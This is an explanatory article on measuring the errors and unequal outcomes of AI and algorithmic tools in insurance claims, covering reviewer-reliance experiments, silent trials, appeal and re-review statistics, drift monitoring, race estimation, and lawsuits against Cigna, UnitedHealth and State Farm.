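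The researchers also compared answers to 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. Accuracy was 38% without a suggestion, 72.9% with a correct one and 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, by about two-thirds. Correct suggestions helped most on hard questions, raising accuracy from 22% to 68%.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone. CORA, an assistant that searches medical literature, then showed them an answer with cited sources, and they could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. No group got a second attempt without CORA, so some of the improvement may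 have come from thinking about the question twice.

The published counts imply that CORA itself was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer. They ended with 128 wrong answers. In 61 of these cases CORA was wrong and the physician didn't correct it, and in the other 67 CORA was right but the physician's final answer was wrong. Putting these results into the same terms as the worked example shows how much rejected advice matters:

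| | Assistant wrong | Errors caught | Sound advice rejected | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10% | 30% | 2% | 8.8% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 34% | 10% | 17.4% |
| Gosciak and colleagues, 35 questions | Varied by design | 18.5% | 27% | Depends on the chatbot |

For the pair to do better than either the person or the assistant alone, the person has to know when to disagree. The physicians' first answer was right in 48 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong. If they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and CORA's, they would have scored 94%. Instead, they abandoned 17 of those 48 right answers and often rejected CORA when it was right.

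If CORA had been wrong between about 24% and 34% of the time, and the physicians had still caught errors and rejected sound advice at the same rates, the pair would have made fewer errors than either CORA or the physicians alone. The unaided physicians were wrong 29% of the time, so pairing would have worked best with an assistant about as accurate as they were. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and reviewers might behave differently with a weaker assistant.

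Other experiments also found that a person working with a model often does better than the person alone, but not necessarily better than the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. In a later trial described by *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without but took longer, and they didn't reliably beat GPT-4 alone. These results don't settle whether an insurer should remove its reviewers, because a test case comes with all the facts needed to answer it, while a real claim file may be missing something that a reviewer can find out by phoning the garage.

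Showing reviewers an assistant's sources can make them more likely to accept its errors, even though the sources are meant to help them decide when to disagree. When CORA was wrong and physicians had started with the right answer, they kept it in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the questions with seemingly supportive citations may have been harder in other ways. Still, the errors placed in a claims test should include some backed by convincing quotations, such as an exclusion copied accurately from the policy but without the exception that cancels it.

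### Bulk sign-off at Cigna

The best-known case of insurance reviewers approving a computer's denials involves PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which the US health insurer Cigna has used for more than a decade. The software, which doesn't use a language model, checks whether the diagnosis code on a bill is on Cigna's list for that test or treatment. If not, the claim goes to one of the company's physicians, called medical directors, to approve the denial.

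In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's physicians had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that physicians signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one said. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take about 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

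One patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a $350 bill after Cigna denied coverage for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna physician upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside physician read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid. Few patients reach an outside review, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal a PxDx denial.

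In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna replied that PxDx matches codes and uses no algorithms, artificial intelligence or machine learning. It said the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, pays 94% of claims automatically and applies only after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care. Doctors can also resubmit a claim with a corrected code. In Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, Cigna said that mismatched claims go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time.

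Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its physicians reviewed the codes, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

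By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask in October to represent other patients and that written arguments continue until March 2027. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

A review time of 1.2 seconds would mean that the physician's signature added almost no protection when the code list was wrong. The denials could still be correct, because a mismatched code can be a valid reason not to pay. A tester could directly measure how much protection the physicians add by inserting claims whose codes don't match but whose medical records justify payment, then counting how many the physicians approve.

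### Should reviewers see a summary at all?

Mello and colleagues would limit AI to approving straightforward requests. They would not give the professionals who judge complex requests AI-curated summaries or recommendations to deny, "even if less time is saved". They argue that many claims staff work under extreme time pressure and know too little about AI to recognise its errors, and they worry that insurers push reviewers to follow the recommendations.

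The main objection to the proposal is cost and delay. Healthcare Economist (2026) reports that AI mostly automates the simplest and cheapest prior authorization requests, while people still have to decide the most complex ones. The number of interactions is also growing, and one provider complained that "my review queue keeps growing". The proposal would withhold help from the requests that take reviewers longest, while US federal rules require faster decisions, as Mello and colleagues acknowledge. Patients with complex conditions could wait longer for treatment.

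How much this matters depends on figures that an insurer can measure. Suppose it reviews 10,000 complex requests a year and a summary saves ten minutes on each. Without summaries, reviewers would need about 1,670 more hours, roughly one full-time employee's work for a year. If dropping the summaries prevented 100 wrongful denials, the insurer would spend about 17 hours of reviewer time to prevent each one, which seems well justified when the treatment is necessary. If it prevented only five, the insurer might protect more patients by keeping the summaries and spending the 1,670 hours on a second review of its denials. The time saving also needs testing, since the chatbot saved the caseworkers almost no time.

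Another objection is that reviewers may need the most help with complex requests. Based on the caseworkers' results, a chatbot would have to be right more than about 80% of the time to improve answers to the easy questions, but being right a third of the time would be enough on the hard ones. This suggests using AI for complex requests, whereas the proposal would keep it for simple ones. But the comparison included only four easy questions, and the unaided caseworkers did little better than guessing on the hard ones. A medical specialist who can already judge a complex request has less to gain from the assistant, and following its mistakes would lower the specialist's accuracy more.

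As a compromise, the reviewer could read the file and record a decision before seeing the assistant's output, as the physicians did with CORA. This prevents the summary from shaping the reviewer's first impression and still lets the reviewer use the output to catch something they missed. However, it saves no reading time, and the physicians sometimes abandoned a correct answer they had already recorded. An insurer could add this as a fourth arm and have reviewers give a reason from the file whenever they change their decision to a denial.

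## Measuring errors in live use

Reference cases and reviewer experiments can suggest how an assistant will perform, but results often get worse once people rely on it. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) cites four healthcare studies that found a large gap between results in testing and in use. It attributes the gap to unstated assumptions, such as that users write clear questions and never follow up. An insurer can learn the size of its own gap only by measuring errors on the claims it receives.

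### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the assistant processes real claims as they arrive, but its output is saved where claims staff can't open it. Staff decide every claim as they did before, and the tester later compares their decisions with the assistant's. As with reference cases, the assistant must see each file as it stood before the decision.

*The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. At first, the model ranked a randomly chosen infant with an obstruction above one without it 90% of the time. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the figure was between 85% and 91% in two further sets of patients. Although this was not a language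 model, a claims assistant could fail for similar reasons, for example if garages have switched to a new invoice template since the insurer collected its test files.

In some silent trials, the right answers become known without anyone having to judge them. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports on a model that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions to a London children's hospital over six months. Each prediction could be scored once the patient went home. Waiting doesn't reveal the right answer to a claim in the same way. The staff's decision is the obvious comparison, but staff make mistakes too, so a disagreement isn't necessarily the assistant's error.

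Experts therefore have to judge the disagreements, preferably without knowing which answer came from the assistant. Suppose the assistant and the staff each decide whether to pay 5,000 claims, and they disagree on 400. The experts side with the assistant on 240 of these and with the staff on 160, so the assistant made 80 fewer mistakes. But both can also be wrong together, for instance about an exclusion that the whole department misreads. The experts judge a random 460 of the 4,600 agreed claims as well and find 9 wrong, which suggests about 90 errors among all the agreed claims. The assistant's error rate is then

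(160 + 90) / 5,000 = 5.0%

and the staff's is (240 + 90) / 5,000 = 6.6%. From the disagreements alone, the tester would have put the assistant's error rate at 3.2%.

Hospitals also use silent trials to settle practical questions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British hospital's X-ray tool whose output radiologists couldn't see during the first phase. Researchers used the results from that phase to choose the tool's settings and prepare its safety documents. An insurer could choose its referral threshold the same way. If a second model will check letters before they go out, that model needs its own silent trial. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) proposes such trials for models that judge clinical output.

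*Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found no formal guidance for silent trials in healthcare and wide differences in terminology and reporting. Before starting a silent trial, an insurer should at least write down how long it will run and what result would justify a release. The season matters as well as the number of claims, because a home insurer that runs its trial in June may receive no claims for frozen pipes.

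A silent trial can't show how people would respond to the output, because no one acts on it. The X-ray researchers chose this design partly to eliminate automation bias, so they couldn't measure that bias. If a claims assistant asks for a police report, nobody passes the request on, and the tester doesn't learn whether the claimant could have supplied one. The tester also can't tell whether claimants would have understood the assistant's refusals or given up.

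### Staged release with random assignment

Zhou recommends a limited rollout for a feature that directly influences what users do, with careful monitoring and stopping criteria set in advance. An insurer might give the assistant 1% of claims, then 10%, then 50%. The insurer should select these claims at random. If managers choose them, they will probably start with the easiest claims and the most enthusiastic team, which will make the assistant look better than it is.

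When the assistant decides claims alone, software can assign each claim at random. This is harder with human reviewers, because their habits can carry over between claims with and without the assistant. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes trials that randomize whole providers or institutions instead. Insurers could similarly randomize teams.

Randomizing teams makes estimates much less precise, because colleagues share a manager and a way of reading the policy, so their decisions resemble one another. With 20 teams of 500 claims each, and a correlation of only 0.01 between claims in the same team, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99. The 10,000 claims provide about as much information as 1,670 independent ones.

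The insurer also has to choose which outcome to compare. The primer describes a trade-off between outcomes that clearly result from the model and outcomes that matter more to patients, such as death rates, but depend on many other things. In claims work, the number of wrongful denials experts later find is closely tied to the assistant. Whether a household fell into debt matters more, but detecting a difference would take a far larger trial. Wrongful denials are the more practical main outcome, and the insurer can also record household debt.

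A stopping rule has to allow for the number of times someone will check it. Suppose that 4% of the staff's denials are wrong, and that experts examine 100 of the assistant's denials each week. If eight wrong denials in a week pause the release, an assistant as good as the staff would have less than a 5% chance of causing a needless pause in any one week, but a 44% chance of causing at least one over 12 weeks. Raising the limit to ten cuts the 12-week chance to 8%. If 12% of the assistant's denials were wrong, the limit of ten would still pause the release in the first week 77% of the time and within two weeks 95% of the time. For some events, such as sending a hospital report to the wrong person, one occurrence should be enough to pause the release.

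Medicine has some published examples to copy, such as the randomized trial in which a chatbot prepared material for some physicians' consultations and not others. But *AI as an intervention* notes that randomized trials are expensive. It makes sense to discard weak versions in a silent trial first, then randomize only the version the insurer expects to keep.

### Why appeals reveal so little

Once the assistant is fully released, nobody else decides the same claims, so there are no disagreements to examine. The insurer then hears about errors mainly from claimants, who often miss underpayments and rarely complain about overpayments. Even someone whose claim is wrongly refused may believe the refusal letter or be too ill to challenge it.

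Suppose an insurer decides 100,000 claims and denies 10,000 of them. Claimants appeal 200 denials, and the insurer reverses 160. The overturn rate, which is the share of appealed denials that the insurer reverses, is 80%. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, this doesn't reveal how many of the 10,000 denials were wrong. If the 9,800 denials that nobody appealed were all correct, the wrongful-denial rate is

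160 / 10,000 = 1.6%

and if they were all wrong, it is

(160 + 9,800) / 10,000 = 99.6%

Neither extreme is likely, but the appeals data can't rule out anything in between. Even if claimants appealed half of all denials and still won 80% of those appeals, the error rate among denials could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

### Random re-review

The insurer can narrow this range by having experts decide a random sample of past claims again without seeing the first decision. Suppose experts re-review 400 of the 10,000 denials and find 32 wrong. The estimated wrongful-denial rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5.7% to 11.1%. That means roughly 800 wrongful denials. Appeals corrected 160 of them, so about 640 people still don't have money that the policy entitles them to.

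The overturn rate was ten times the real error rate in this example because claimants were good at picking which denials to appeal. Of the denials they appealed, 80% were wrong, compared with about 6.5% of the rest.

The experts should get denials and approvals in the same batch, without letters, payment records or handlers' notes that reveal the outcome. They will still make some mistakes. If they miss 10% of wrongful denials and wrongly fault 3% of sound ones, the correction formula for graders turns the observed 8% into a true rate of about 5.7%. A second expert should therefore confirm each error the first one finds.

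HHS OIG's 2022 study of Medicare Advantage denials was a random re-review of this kind, and its figure of 13% for prior authorization is much more informative than any overturn rate. But it covered only denials, so it couldn't detect wrongful payments, or underpayments among the approvals. For those, the insurer needs a separate sample. Suppose experts also re-review 600 of the 90,000 approvals:

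| Decisions | Re-reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in all such decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 denials | 400 | 32 wrongly refused | 800 |
| 90,000 approvals | 600 | 6 underpaid | 900 |
| The same 90,000 approvals | The same 600 | 12 overpaid or not payable | 1,800 |

To combine the two samples, the tester weights each error rate by the share of decisions it represents:

0.10 × 8% + 0.90 × 3% = 0.8% + 2.7% = 3.5%

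Pooling the files would give 50 errors in 1,000, or 5%, which is too high because the experts re-reviewed one denial in 25 but only one approval in 150. The 95% confidence interval for the combined rate runs from about 2.2% to 4.8%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the approvals. An insurer that wants a more precise overall rate should re-review more approvals, while one that mainly wants to know about wrongful refusals should re-review more denials.

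In this example, underpayment harmed slightly more claimants than refusal did. The estimate of 900 underpaid claimants rests on only six cases, so the true number could be between about 410 and 1,950. An insurer that checked only its denials would have missed all of them.

The insurer should pay the people whose claims the experts found were wrongly denied, and then look for similar cases. If 20 of the 32 wrongful denials involve the same exclusion, it can search all 10,000 denials for that exclusion and decide those claims again.

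### Current appeal figures in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage has the most detailed public data on appeals. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed. Insurers therefore reversed about 9.3% of all denials on appeal and upheld another 2.2%. If insurers decided every appeal correctly, between 9.3% and 97.8% of all denials were wrong, depending on how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

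*Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (KFF, 2026) reports that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The reversal rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. The 2025 figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the drop in the reversal rate from 80.7% to 67% doesn't show that decisions improved.

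Insurers have to publish these percentages but not the numbers behind them. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* includes both. Under the contract it covers, the insurer denied 2,461 non-urgent requests, received 152 appeals and reversed the denial in 147 of them (97%). Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H2246 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics*, which covers a smaller contract, reports an overturn rate of 88%, but that is seven of only eight appeals. If one more of those appeals had failed, the rate would have been 75%.

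A reversal on appeal doesn't prove that the original denial was wrong. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document, so the denial may have been reasonable given what the insurer had. Insurers also have a reason to reverse denials themselves. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), a denial that the insurer upholds goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's quality rating. If few people appeal, reversing their denials costs the insurer little.

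The same analysis gives figures for three kinds of care after a hospital stay:

| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |

As a share of all denials, reversals were about 17% for nursing facilities and 13% for each of the other two kinds of care. The last column shows a much larger gap, so a tester who treated it as an error rate would conclude that decisions about nursing facilities were by far the worst. The low appeal rate for nursing facilities may mean that mainly people with strong cases appealed, although the three kinds of care also differ in other ways.

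### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, treat an overturn rate as an error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, a critical account of the insurer, describes the case of Gene Lokken, whose estate is now the lead plaintiff. Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

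The dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million earlier patients and estimates, among other things, how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. It is a prediction tool, not a language model. In Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, UnitedHealth's Optum division says the tool isn't generative AI.

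The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) calls nH Predict a model "that Defendants know has a 90% error rate". Potter and Healthcare Dive explain that this is the share of appealed denials that were overturned. The original *Class Action Complaint* (2023) also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. These two figures are consistent with a wrongful-denial rate anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. The range widens as the appeal rate falls, because the 90% covers only denials that were appealed.

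The 0.2% figure is doubtful for these patients. Healthcare Dive attributes it to a KFF analysis of denials in 2021, but KFF's figures for prior authorization in Medicare Advantage are much higher, at 7.5% in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. Those may not apply exactly either, since patients like Lokken lost their coverage partway through a stay.

nH Predict predicts lengths of stay, so even a reliable wrongful-denial rate would not measure its error. To measure that, a tester would compare the predicted number of days with the number the patient needed. The number of days the patient stayed is a poor substitute, because if the insurer stops paying on the predicted day, many patients will go home that day and the prediction will look accurate. Potter writes that internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's projection. The London hospital avoided this problem by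 hiding its model's predictions from clinicians.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that only physicians deny care, after reviewing each patient individually and without relying on nH Predict. Care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, can approve care but not deny it. They use the tool to plan patients' discharge and to help set dates for reviewing whether a patient still needs the facility.

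By that account, the tool could still influence who loses cover, because an earlier review lets the insurer stop paying sooner. The insurer could test this by hiding the predictions from a random half of its coordinators, then having experts review again a sample of denials from both halves.

HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) has newer data on naviHealth, from requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. NaviHealth handled half of the requests to the 19 insurers studied and denied 14% of them. Insurers denied 11% of the requests they handled themselves, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that people appealed. UnitedHealth's own denials were reversed in 99.7% of appeals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

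These figures don't measure nH Predict, because UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023. But when almost every appealed denial is overturned, there is a strong case for having an independent reviewer check the denials that nobody appealed.

The court has also cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital stays more than doubled once it began using the contractor naviHealth and the tool nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

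In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving contract claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) made the company hand over internal documents but did not decide whether nH Predict was used for coverage decisions. In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denied the allegations and noted that the court had not certified a class, so the plaintiffs could not yet represent other patients.

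Under the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The case could end without anyone establishing an error rate, because the remaining question is who made the decisions, not whether they were right.

### Monitoring for changes over time

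An error rate measured in March may no longer be accurate in September, because the assistant, the policies and the claims can all change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for clear ownership, feedback channels and plans for withdrawing a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor and retire their models. Insurers can borrow much of the method for monitoring from industrial quality control.

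The simplest check, which Zhou recommends, is to rerun a fixed set of cases after every change to the system. Suppose the old version gets 40 of 500 cases wrong and the new one gets 32 wrong. The new version might have fixed 20 cases and broken 12 others. Someone should read those 12 before the release. If rerunning them gives the same wrong answers and nine involve the same exclusion, the insurer should fix that fault first.

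A policy change can make the reference answers out of date. Suppose that from 1 July Laura's policy covers spoiled food after an eight-hour power cut instead of a 12-hour one. A ten-hour cut on 3 July is covered, but one on 28 June is not, even if Laura claims in August. The test set needs both cases, because the assistant could get either wrong by retrieving the wrong version of the policy.

The insurer should also run the set every week or so even when it has changed nothing, in case the supplier has changed something. It should hide some cases from the developers, because if they adjust the prompt until all 500 cases pass, the set no longer indicates how the assistant will do on new claims.

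Fixed cases can't detect drift in the claims, a gradual change in what claimants send. To detect it, the insurer can monitor figures such as the denial rate, the referral rate and the average payment. Suppose it normally denies 10% of 2,000 claims a week. The standard error is 0.67 percentage points, so an alarm set at three standard errors goes off above about 12% or below about 8%. Chance alone would set it off about once in seven years, but an insurer that monitors 50 such figures would get a false alarm about every seven weeks.

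This alarm is slow to detect small changes. If the denial rate rose to 11%, the alarm would take about 14 weeks on average to go off, and the insurer would have made about 270 extra denials by then. A cumulative sum detects small changes sooner. Each week, the insurer takes the amount by which the denial rate exceeds 10%, subtracts half a standard error, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. Its alarm goes off when the total passes five standard errors, or about 3.35 points. With the rate at 11%, the total grows by about 0.67 points a week and passes the limit in the sixth week.

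An alarm shows only that something has changed. For example, a hailstorm can raise the denial rate if many people claim for damage that their policies exclude. If the assistant's results on the fixed cases have also changed, the assistant is probably behaving differently. If they haven't, the mix of incoming claims has probably changed. In either case, a random re-review of recent decisions can show whether errors have increased. The insurer needs regular re-reviews even without an alarm, because wrongful denials and wrongful payments can both rise while the overall denial rate stays the same.

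Complaints are a poor way to count errors. If the insurer rewrites its letters so that claimants understand how to appeal, complaints and appeals may double even though the decisions are no worse. But a single complaint can reveal a fault that affects many people. Suppose a cyclist complains that the assistant refused his theft claim because he had no receipt, though his policy doesn't require one. The insurer should correct his claim, add the case to the fixed set, and search for every other claim that the assistant refused for the same reason.

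Staff can report incidents that claimants never see, such as a reviewer catching a letter addressed to the wrong driver. They should record what the assistant did even if no harm followed, because another reviewer might miss the next error. Staff who recover overpayments should report them too.

To trace the other people affected, the insurer has to store the model version, the prompt and the retrieved policy passages with each decision. Without that record, it might correct the cyclist's claim but be unable to find the others.

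## Measuring unequal outcomes among real claimants

Paired tests can miss unequal treatment because they change only the claimant's identity. Both versions of the claim have the same receipts, use the same English, come from the same town and go to the same reviewer, while real claims differ in all of these. Someone writing in her third language may get more requests for clarification, a rural claimant may wait weeks for a repairer's estimate, and a claims handler may be more patient with some callers than with others.

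Comparing the outcomes of real claims shows the combined effect of these differences. It is less reliable for identifying their cause, because the groups may also claim for different things.

### Equal approval rates, unequal errors

The simplest measure is the approval-rate ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest rate of any group. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-fifths rule, a US guideline from 1978. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.8 indicates disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

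The rule is too lenient for insurance claims, because insurers approve most of them. If an insurer approves 95% of one group's claims, it can approve as few as 76% of another's and still pass. The second group's denial rate would then be 24%, nearly five times the first group's 5%.

Even a ratio of exactly 1 can hide a serious problem. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each have 100 denials, and experts examine all of them:

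| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 900 | 900 |
| Correctly denied | 95 | 80 |
| Wrongly denied | 5 | 20 |
| Valid claims, if every approval was right | 905 | 920 |
| Share of valid claims wrongly denied | 0.55% | 2.17% |

The approval-rate ratio is 900/900 = 1, but group B has four times as many wrongful denials. The gap in wrongful denial rates is 2.17% − 0.55%, or about 1.6 percentage points. Group B also has more valid claims, so correct decisions would have given it the higher approval rate.

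With 25 wrongful denials, chance would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time. If the experts had instead re-reviewed 40 random denials from each group and found two wrong in A and eight in B, chance would produce a split that uneven about one time in ten. A random re-review large enough to measure the overall error rate may therefore be too small to compare groups.

Cen and colleagues note that approval rates avoid a problem with estimating error rates, which is that some wrong refusals can't be identified. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. Insurance denials are easier to check, because an expert can compare the claim with the policy. But an expert who sees only the file may agree with a denial for missing receipts, even if the policy allowed photographs instead and nobody told the claimant. The experts should therefore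 also check what the insurer asked the claimant for.

### Which differences to adjust for

Some differences in approval rates have a legitimate cause. Suppose an insurer approves 95% of storm claims and 60% of claims for slow leaks, which its policies often exclude, and that these rates are correct and the same for both groups. If 80% of group A's claims and 50% of group B's are for storms, the overall approval rates are

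group A: 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88.0%

group B: 0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 60% = 77.5%

The raw gap is 10.5 points, but it disappears when the tester compares storm claims with storm claims and leaks with leaks. The gap after adjusting for claim facts is therefore zero. When there are many facts to adjust for, testers usually estimate the adjusted gap with a regression, a statistical model that compares the groups while holding the other recorded facts constant.

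The same arithmetic can hide unfair treatment. Suppose the two groups file identical kinds of claims, but a fraud screen flags 10% of group A's and 30% of group B's. The insurer approves 95% of unflagged claims and 70% of flagged ones, so overall approval is 92.5% for A and 87.5% for B. If the tester adjusts for the flag, the five-point gap disappears, because both groups have the same approval rate among flagged claims and among unflagged claims. But if the screen flags group B's honest claimants more often without good reason, the adjustment hides the unfair treatment that the test should detect.

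A tester can safely adjust for facts that the policy makes relevant and that the insurer didn't create, such as the cause of the loss or the coverage limit. Adjusting for fraud scores, earlier investigations or the number of documents requested is risky, because these come from the insurer's own process. Missing documents are harder to classify, because the claimant may have ignored a reasonable request or may never have received one in a language she could read. The tester should report the gap with and without the disputed adjustments, so readers can see how much the result depends on them.

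### Estimating race from a name and address

Many insurers don't record their customers' race, so they have to estimate it to compare outcomes. A common US method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census data on the racial makeup of people who share the claimant's surname, then adjusts for where the claimant lives.

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black. The claimant's neighbourhood is home to four of every 100,000 Black Americans and one of every 100,000 White Americans. Ignoring other groups, the probability that the claimant is Black is

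(0.40 × 4) / (0.40 × 4 + 0.60 × 1) = 1.6 / 2.2 ≈ 73%

The calculation assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated. A later version, BIFSG, also uses the first name.

Many Black and White Americans share surnames, so the address often determines the result. The method will probably label a Black family in a mostly White suburb as White. It can also misclassify people who took a spouse's surname, and it works poorly for people of more than one race.

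Mistakes in labelling claimants' race make a gap look smaller if they are unrelated to how claims turn out. Suppose the insurer wrongly denies 2% of Black claimants and 0.5% of White ones. If 20% of the people labelled Black are White, and 5% of those labelled White are Black, the measured rates are 1.7% and about 0.6%. The measured gap is then about 1.1 percentage points, while the real gap is 1.5.

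The mistakes can also exaggerate a gap. Suppose claims take longer in mostly Black neighbourhoods because few repairers work there. Black claimants who live elsewhere get paid sooner, but the method counts many of them as White. The measured gap is then larger than the real one.

Asking claimants their race or ethnicity would be more accurate than estimating it, but privacy and anti-discrimination rules limit this. EU data protection law prohibits using data on ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, and the prohibition may also cover estimates. US federal rules generally stop lenders from asking applicants their race outside mortgage lending. Where an insurer may ask, some claimants will decline, and those who answer may not be typical. An outside body that already holds people's self-reported race or ethnicity could match it to the claims and return only group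 totals, but the insurer would need a legal basis for sharing the claims data. Whichever method it uses, the insurer should keep the information away from claims staff and the assistant.

### Colorado's draft test

In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator published a draft rule that uses such estimates to test whom life insurers accept and what they charge. A 2021 state law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate.

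Under the draft, the insurer estimates each applicant's race with BIFSG, then uses a regression to compare the approval rates of Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those of White applicants. The regression adjusts for only a few factors, such as age, sex, tobacco use, and the type and size of the policy. If a difference is statistically significant at the 5% level and is at least five percentage points, the insurer has to investigate which variables contribute to it. For prices, the threshold is a 5% difference in the premium per $1,000 of cover.

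Colorado had not made the draft final by late 2025, and it doesn't cover claims. If it were applied to claims, it would detect the five-point gap from the fraud screen, provided nobody adjusted for the flag. It would miss a four-point gap at any insurer, however many claimants were affected, and it could miss larger gaps at small insurers. For example, if an insurer approves 90% of its many White claimants and 85 of its 100 Black claimants, the difference isn't statistically significant. The two groups with 100 denials each would also pass, because the test doesn't account for which denials were wrong.

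### Huskey v. State Farm

A lawsuit against the US home insurer State Farm shows how hard it is to establish unequal treatment from outside the company. Jacqueline Huskey sued in Illinois in December 2022, and Riian Wynn later joined her. Both are Black and want to represent Black policyholders in six Midwestern states. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, filed in March 2023, they allege that State Farm's claims-screening software subjects Black homeowners to more scrutiny and longer delays. Approval rates would not reveal the alleged harm if the insurer eventually paid everyone.

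Wynn's own case resembles a paired test. In March 2022 a storm tore the roof covering off her townhouse and the three attached to it. She and a White neighbour, also insured by State Farm, filed claims on the same day for similar damage. According to the complaint, Wynn had to supply more documents, waited about three months longer and received less complete coverage. But this is only one pair, and some difference between the two homes or claims could explain the result.

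The broader evidence is a 2021 survey of State Farm policyholders by the polling company YouGov:

| Outcome | White respondents (648) | Black respondents (151) | Probability of a chance result, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid within a month | 39% | 30% | Below 5% |
| Asked for extra documents | 46% | 64% | Below 1% |
| Needed three or more interactions with staff | 49% | 58% | Below 10% |

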